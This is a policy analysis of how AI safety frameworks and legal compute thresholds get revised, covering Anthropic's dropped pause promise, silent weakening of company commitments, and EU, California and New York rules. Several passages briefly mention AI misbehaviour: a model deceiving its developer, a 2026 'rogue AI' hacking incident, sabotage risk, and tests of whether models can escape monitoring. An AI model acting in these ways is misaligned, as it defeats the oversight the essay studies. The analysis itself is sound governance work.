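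The vaccine rule later changed again. In September 2025, a reconstituted ACIP voted to recommend separate injections for all children under four, according to Scientific American's *Here's What Happened at RFK, Jr.'s Overhauled Vaccine Panel Meeting*. Kulldorff, the developer of MaxSPRT, chaired the panel. In March 2026, a federal judge suspended the appointments of 13 of the 15 members and every vote since June 2025. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that most of the panel had joined through a rushed process that bypassed the usual vetting. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that by October a government lawyer was telling an appeals court that the ruling had left the committee unable to meet. Good monitoring helps little if nobody has undisputed authority to act on it.

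### Signposts and adaptive pathways

Planners in other fields often decide in advance what evidence should make them change their plans. In assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are essential and could plausibly fail. For each one they choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

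Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, add a sequence of measures. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal and map which measures could follow it. They then set a trigger early enough to put the next measure in place before the current one fails.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012 to protect London from tidal flooding, is a well-known use of adaptive pathways. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and can bring work forward or delay it as they change. In the plan's 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

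This is harder for AI than for the Environment Agency, which can wait for years of tide readings and still have decades to build. With a twofold margin, the six-month testing interval is too long once time horizons double in less than six months. If the doubling time is shortening by one month a year and a new testing schedule takes six months to introduce, the trigger should be a doubling time of 6.5 months. But METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 spans nearly two months, so nobody could reliably tell 6.5 months from 6.

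Signposts also cover only the failures that planners thought of. Someone who chose training compute as the signpost in 2023 would have had no warning of gains from letting models use more compute when they answer. Mengesha adds that signposts need constant funding and specialist staff. Without these, signposts become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Companies have a reason to keep their triggers vague, because precise triggers limit what they can do under competitive pressure.

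### Rules that depend less on detection

The alternative is to write rules that work acceptably in several capability regimes. Xavier recommends that public bodies design rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at about its present pace or accelerates substantially. Xavier also recommends reviewing them every three or six months. Mengesha describes a more formal method, robust decision making, in which analysts test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the ones where it fails. People who disagree about which future is likely can still agree that a policy fails in too many of them.

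Robust rules are more burdensome when the feared change does not happen. Testing often enough for horizons that double every 89 days takes 4.8 rounds of tests a year, compared with 2.2 for the older pace of one doubling every 196 days. Suppose a lasting acceleration has a 20% chance of starting in any year, and detecting it and changing the schedule would take 18 months. A company that relied on detection would then spend an average of 3.6 months under an outdated schedule for each year of operation. The extra 2.6 rounds are worthwhile if a month under the outdated schedule does more harm than about three-quarters of a round of tests costs. That condition is easy to meet for a company with dangerous models, but it would be much harder to meet for a robust rule that kept every new model off the market for a year.

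Societal resilience reduces the harm from AI without requiring anyone to identify the current regime. For example, hospitals that install security updates quickly are safer whether attackers' tools improve slowly or fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, a year's delay in detecting faster progress matters less, because much of the harm would come later and society could use the time to prepare.

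That argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has it, and one group with a dangerous model could do great damage while most organisations are still deciding whether to use AI. Resilience also takes years to build, and Mengesha describes an incentive problem, since a few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread across society. Mengesha supports much more investment in resilience but still ranks prevention first for existential risks, since a society cannot recover from a catastrophe that destroys it.

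## How AI companies revise their own safety frameworks

A company that writes its own safety framework also decides when the framework is out of date. It knows its models better than any regulator does, but it loses money whenever a rule delays a release. Companies have revised their frameworks often enough for outsiders to see which rules they keep and which they drop.

### What starts a review

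Companies can review their frameworks on set dates or after particular events. Microsoft uses set dates. It used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how company frameworks have changed. If time horizons double every 105 days, they grow 11-fold in twelve months.

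In its 2024 framework, Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. If performance is measured by METR's time horizon, a sixfold rise takes about nine months at the same pace, so the quarterly evaluation would have come first except after a very large jump. Naver dropped the sixfold rule in July 2026 in favour of separate criteria for context, use and impact.

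Anthropic's old rule was more sensitive. Until February 2026, it required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. At double that pace, a fourfold rise takes less than four months. The rule therefore shortened the testing interval whenever progress sped up enough, without anyone first having to diagnose a change of trend.

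Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it also analyses any model it deploys that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. These conditions depend on evidence, but the policy gives no number for "significantly".

Other companies have removed numbers too. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. Since September 2025 it has referred only to "historical rates", so an analyst no longer knows which baseline to use. In June 2026, xAI dropped its numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a standard test and adopted a general criterion for acceptable risk. Companies have some reason to distrust numbers, because tests saturate and baselines become outdated,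 but replacing those numbers with vague phrases makes the next regime shift harder to notice.

Most of these clauses trigger an assessment of models, not of the framework, so a company can complete them on time for years without asking whether its thresholds still make sense. Microsoft's yearly discussion does cover the framework itself. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, is asked to propose updates "as needed".

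### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

Elsewhere it is often harder to tell who is responsible. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies in December 2025, found that many did not specify who had the final say over major steps such as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

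The same assessment found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. It noted that without a published change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. *Silent Revision* tries to measure how often commitments weaken this way, which the assessment did not do.

### Changes without notice

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

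Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision. A change was announced if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the company named the commitment, or its general type, without saying how it had changed. All other changes were classed as silent.

Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 36% of these changes, partly announced 34%, and did not announce the other 30%. Zhu's headline figure of 64% unannounced includes the partly announced changes. The table gives the latest revision that Zhu traced in full for each company, leaving out a minor Anthropic update.

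| Company and revision | Company's account | Material changes | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Announcement in prose | 86 | 28 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 (April 2025) | List of 12 items | 42 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List of 6 items | 27 | 14 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List of 7 items | 81 | 27 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 version | List of 6 items | 21 | 3 |
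| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | Explanation in prose | 24 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 version | None | 44 | 0 |

In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its framework made outside evaluation optional, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in the same revision that removed the doubling from its research threshold. Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it did not mention the list in its account of version 3.0. Such a list could have helped the company notice a danger its thresholds did not cover.

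In March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework without changing the version number. The original version 1.1 covered models that matched or exceeded the frontier, but the file that replaced it covered only models that exceeded the frontier.

Of 306 material changes that companies made to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to slightly under half of all changes.

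Companies seem to announce weakenings of their safety frameworks less clearly than strengthenings, but they do not seem to leave weakenings unannounced much more often. They only partly announced 37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings. They did not announce 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all.

A redline marks every edit to a document, so it leaves out no changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced all 61 commitments through the small update from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the accompanying prose notes did not clearly identify two of them.

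The study has important limits. Apart from Zhu, the only coders were Claude models, which helped with the original coding and carried out the reliability checks. Their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Two of these models agreed with Zhu only moderately on how clearly companies had announced their changes, with agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the share of silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, but the combined share of silent and partly announced changes fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore fairly safe, but the number of changes they never mention is less certain. Zhu also did not compare AI companies with other industries and makes no claim about intent.

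### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, is the clearest case of a company deliberately abandoning a safety rule. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also written the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 essay on if-then commitments.

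*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists other changes. Anthropic now specified safeguards for only one level of ability beyond its current models, instead of two. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to argue formally that it had reduced the risks from any model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It kept the protections already in place and added Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

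Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models tend to arrive before such studies finish. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

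Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This was a forecast, and Anthropic conceded in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". The evidence for revising the ambiguous thresholds was therefore stronger than the evidence for giving up the promise to pause.

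The timing of the revision also invites suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and its accompanying formal argument. In the company's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, which covered much of the same material.

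Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits in a report that risk is high but justifies deployment anyway, it will attract much less public scrutiny than it would have by breaking a promise to pause. They add that other companies may cite the change to justify weakening their own promises. Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

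Their overall view nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. The old promise had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They argue that admitting this is better than retaining a promise the company will not honor. They compare the new policy with pausing and falling behind, and with retaining the promise but using the escape clause. Another possibility was to retain the promise but let an independent body decide whether the escape clause applied.

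Later events partly support both sides. Six weeks after version 3.0, Meta changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That fits the worry about imitation, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced Meta, and Meta's new rule still requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused releases in November. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to hold models back without a binding promise, but it can end the pause when it chooses.

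### What a commitment is worth

A promise to pause is useful because the company will be tempted to break it. Suppose that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would gain the company 10 and do expected harm of 30, of which the company would bear 5. Before the model exists, the company may gladly promise not to release it, because the promise wins the trust of staff, customers and governments. Once the model is ready, the company already has that trust, and a release would leave it better off by 5. It will keep the promise only if it would lose more than 5 by breaking it, through damage to its reputation, penalties or departing staff. If the company can revise the rule quietly, it loses less by breaking the promise, and the rule may not restrain it at all.

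But conditions may have changed so much that the rule prevents a harmless release. Let *q* be the probability of this. If the rule is still right, keeping it avoids harm of 30 and gives up a gain of 10, so it is worth 20. If it is out of date, keeping it wastes 10. On average, a fixed rule is worth

20(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 20 − 30*q*

compared with having no rule. Now suppose an independent reviewer decides whether to keep the rule and is right 80% of the time. The value becomes

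0.8 × 20(1 − *q*) − 0.2 × 10*q* = 16 − 18*q*.

The fixed rule is better when *q* is below one third, the reviewed rule is better between one third and 89%, and above 89% the company should drop the rule. If the rule has a 3% chance of becoming outdated each month, *q* passes one third after 14 months. In this example, the rule should be very hard to change for about a year and then open to independent review. It should stay hard to change for longer if the potential harm is greater. If the harm were 100 instead of 30, the fixed rule would be better until *q* reached 69%.

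Anthropic's experience supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because the policy required those filters before the company could release certain models. But a rule that has become too burdensome can also distort the evidence, so that it still looks strict but no longer gives reliable warning. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

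### Evidence or convenience

Even an honest revision can leave out important evidence. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality. Anthropic had evidence about the quality of its tests, but the right interval also depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI later dated the start of faster progress to April 2024, about six months before Anthropic extended the interval.

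A condition written in advance would have made the company check whether a longer interval between tests was justified. For example, the condition could have allowed a longer interval only if time horizons would less than double between tests. A six-month interval meets that condition at METR's long-run growth rate, but not at the faster rate METR measured for models since 2024. The data available in October 2024 might have been too noisy to show which rate applied, but the company would then have had to justify the longer interval despite that uncertainty.

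A company should state the conditions for loosening a rule as specifically as the conditions for tightening it, even if loosening requires more certainty. It should choose both before it knows the results, because if it sets only the conditions for tightening, it can later loosen the rule on any evidence it likes.

It also helps to check which requirements the company was about to face when it made a revision. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for some of its models. That same month, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards to exclude sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published a redline showing the change, but the standard became easier to meet just as the company had to meet it, and a change with that timing needs especially good evidence.

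Companies can make their revisions easier to check by keeping the old texts. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company completes or substantially changes. Changes to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework are harder to check. Zhu found a change log describing four versions, but the company's portal no longer offered the first three. Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, because even a redline doesn't show which edits matter or what effect they have.

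Outside review is the weakest part of Anthropic's process for changing its safety policy. External reviewers assess its Risk Reports, and a separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but the policy does not require either to examine proposed changes. Anthropic could ask reviewers who already see its unredacted reports to comment on a draft change and the evidence for it before the board votes. It may soon have a chance to do this, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

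### When competitors move ahead

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what competitors do. Anthropic's clause has changed with each major version.

| Framework | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, and must press the US government to act |
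| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but need not delay a release |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | Competitors' models already pose similar risks | Google DeepMind may take this into account when deciding on deployment |

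Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Williams and Freund explain that under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, it therefore now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas before it would have kept the stronger ones.

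The case for these clauses is that a company's restraint may achieve little if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But several companies can use this argument at once. Suppose one unsafe model creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and a second raises it to 12%. If two companies each assume the other will release its model, each will conclude that its own release adds only 2 percentage points. Both then release their models, creating a 12% risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that judging risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

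The argument is sound only if the competitor would release its model regardless of what the company did, which is easier to establish after a release than before one. OpenAI's clause depends on an actual release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's second version also applied to developers that were "on track" to pass a threshold, which requires predicting how a rival's private work will progress.

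If comparisons with competitors play a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report. A further safeguard would be to end any relaxation of standards automatically once the competitor that prompted it improves its protections or withdraws its model. Without such a rule, a brief lapse by one company could permanently lower the standard for all of them.

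## How regulators revise legal thresholds

Changing a threshold written into law usually requires another law, whereas a company can revise its own safety framework at a board meeting. The main example is the threshold for training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models their strictest rules cover.

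### Two lines drawn in training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to judge, Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

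California's SB 53 applies its compute threshold more strictly. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody can designate a model below that threshold as a frontier model, whatever it can do. This is according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report on release, and must also publish and follow a safety framework if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

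Both laws rest on the assumption that the most capable models are among those that take the most compute to train. California's law depends on this more heavily because it has no way to correct for a capable model trained with little compute.

The laws also count compute differently. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting work to a later phase of training. The EU count is broader because the Act's recitals also mention generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The total is above 10²⁶, but on a literal reading California counts only the 7 × 10²⁵. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer queries.

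### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company trains its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some took much less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

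The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes, based on McCandlish's clarification, that the figures include reinforcement learning. Most of the models therefore appear to fall below the threshold by California's own method of counting, but a reply in the same thread points out that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still be above it.

Training one model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law requires transparency reports only for models that are themselves above the threshold. A company could therefore release a record-setting model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without having to report on it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a more secretive company could choose not to.

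Kaplan's data also show how much ability can come from the later phases of training. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first phase. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's AECI. At the company's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that 10-point gain equals about nine months of progress. Operations used for reinforcement learning count towards the legal threshold, but each need not add the same ability as one used for pretraining.

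In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but objected that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. Limiting loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

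A faster drop in loss can also be a false alarm. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured progress in capabilities has not sped up to match, and researchers do not agree on why.

### The hack that California's law did not cover

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. McCandlish blames reliance on the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

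A lower compute threshold might not have been enough. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Under the final text, a developer must report deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. A break-in that led to none of these would not have to be reported, even if the model had been trained with 10²⁷ operations. California would have to revise both the compute threshold and the definition of an incident.

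### How fast a compute line goes out of date

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by assuming that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

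At that rate, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. This is close to the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June. IT之家 reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 but called 10²⁶ a starting point.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year, mostly because the three Llama families imply different values of *k*. With a 50-fold annual fall, a legal threshold becomes ten times too high in seven months; with no improvement, it never goes out of date. The method also assumes that better training methods help equally at every scale, but *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many help large training runs more than small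 ones. Regulators should therefore prefer estimates from models close to the threshold.

The right threshold depends on what lawmakers want it to cover, so even an exact rate would not be enough to set it. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training methods improve, while one meant to cover only the leading models has to follow the compute those models use, which can rise.

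David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, takes the second view in objecting to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that some record-setting models had used less than a tenth of 10²⁷ operations, which weakened the first part of the argument.

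SB 53 contains both aims. The state's reviewers must keep the definition focused on the frontier, but the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The two aims could lead to very different thresholds in the EU. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² three years later. Lowering the EU threshold that far would make sense only if the best models of 2023 were dangerous enough to need these rules.

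### Why compute can still be a first filter

SB 53 calls for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is a simple measure, and developers can apply it before training because they plan their compute budgets in advance, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. But compute is hard for outsiders to verify, since companies keep the figures secret and outsiders have misjudged how much Anthropic used.

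Compute also remains a rough guide to ability among models trained with similar methods. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, or eight months of progress at the frontier. Most models far below the compute threshold are therefore well behind the frontier, and a regulator can exclude them without testing each one. McCandlish himself says that compute is still an important foundation for AI research, but he wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

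Regulators could sensibly set a low compute threshold that triggers only light duties, such as registering a model and running standard tests, and use the test results to decide whether heavier duties apply. Under the cost-ratio rule, many false alarms are acceptable at this threshold because a needless report does little harm. Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development combines tests of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building them. It would give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal processes.

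This arrangement also answers much of Sacks's objection, because a small developer would face only the light duties unless its model did well on the tests. Anthropic's recommendation goes further and exempts small developers entirely, but it would miss one that found an unusually efficient way to train a dangerous model.

McCandlish expects a 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals. Still, the extra reporting would be a small burden for Anthropic, since it already publishes much of what such laws require.

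### Who can move the line

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a measure that updates part of a law without reopening the whole law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months.

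The Commission can designate a single model more quickly than it can adopt a delegated act. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on evidence such as test results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A delegated act is better suited than designation to a lasting change in how much compute such models need, rather than a single surprising model.

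The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, leaves some threshold revisions to companies. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories review their own safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if there is a clear need. They give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of any update within five business days. These updates can change a company's own capability thresholds but not the legal threshold.

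California twice considered giving officials a power similar to the Commission's but did not enact it either time. Proposed amendments to an earlier bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have let a new state division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed this power and instead asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year.

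The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. At that pace, a new definition would become law in autumn 2027 and normally take effect in January 2028, although a two-thirds vote can make a California law effective at once. Evidence that arrives just after one report may also have to wait a year for the next. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the threshold would be 36 times too high after two years. In November, California's governor also announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

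New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The threshold is part of the statute, so changing it would ordinarily require another vote by the legislature. Starting in January 2028, the office must report to the legislature with any recommendations for updating the law. The latest amendment to the Act took 80 days from introduction to signature and takes effect nine months after signature.

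| Route | Who detects the change | Main data | Time to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission | Developers' notifications and documents, model tests | Drafting, then three to six months |
| EU designation of one model | Commission or scientific panel | The same, plus the number of users | No fixed period and no new law |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Its own tests and incidents | Review within 12 months |
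| California statute | Department of Technology | Published research and advice from industry and academics | About one to two years |
| New York statute | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports and risk summaries | First recommendations in 2028, then a new law |

### What regulators can and cannot see

The EU has the best access of the three. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself and request their documentation, which Kyrychenko and colleagues say includes the computing resources used to train them. The main gap is models that companies use only internally, because most of the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

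California's Department of Technology reviews the compute threshold in the state's law, but the law does not list training compute among the things developers must report. Developers send incident reports within 15 days, and a summary of risks from internal models every three months, to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The law lets that office pass incident reports to other agencies but does not mention passing on the risk summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The Department of Technology must therefore detect when the threshold is out of date without any right to the figures that would show it. A month before the department's first report was due, some of the best evidence came from a company that chose to publish it.

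*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules while government bodies check companies' claims. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also needs information about training compute.

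New York may be able to fill the gap before California does. Its office must receive incident reports within 72 hours, and it could probably use its power to add reporting requirements to require reports on compute. It would then have the evidence to recommend a new threshold, though it could not set one.

The size of one training run would still not show how quickly a company's research is speeding up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to research new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. With these figures, a regulator could notice a company moving computing power into internal research months before a new model appeared.

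### Acting by order instead of by rule

Governments can also act on a particular model without changing any threshold. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

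An order of this kind is far faster than any route for changing a law. Early access also lets officials test a model before the public has it, an opportunity that California and New York lack. Both advantages matter most when a model could do irreversible harm within weeks of release.

Companies cannot prepare for an unpublished threshold. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often it will stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Companies that object also have limited protection, because the main US export-control law exempts decisions from the usual public comment requirements and most ordinary routes to court review.

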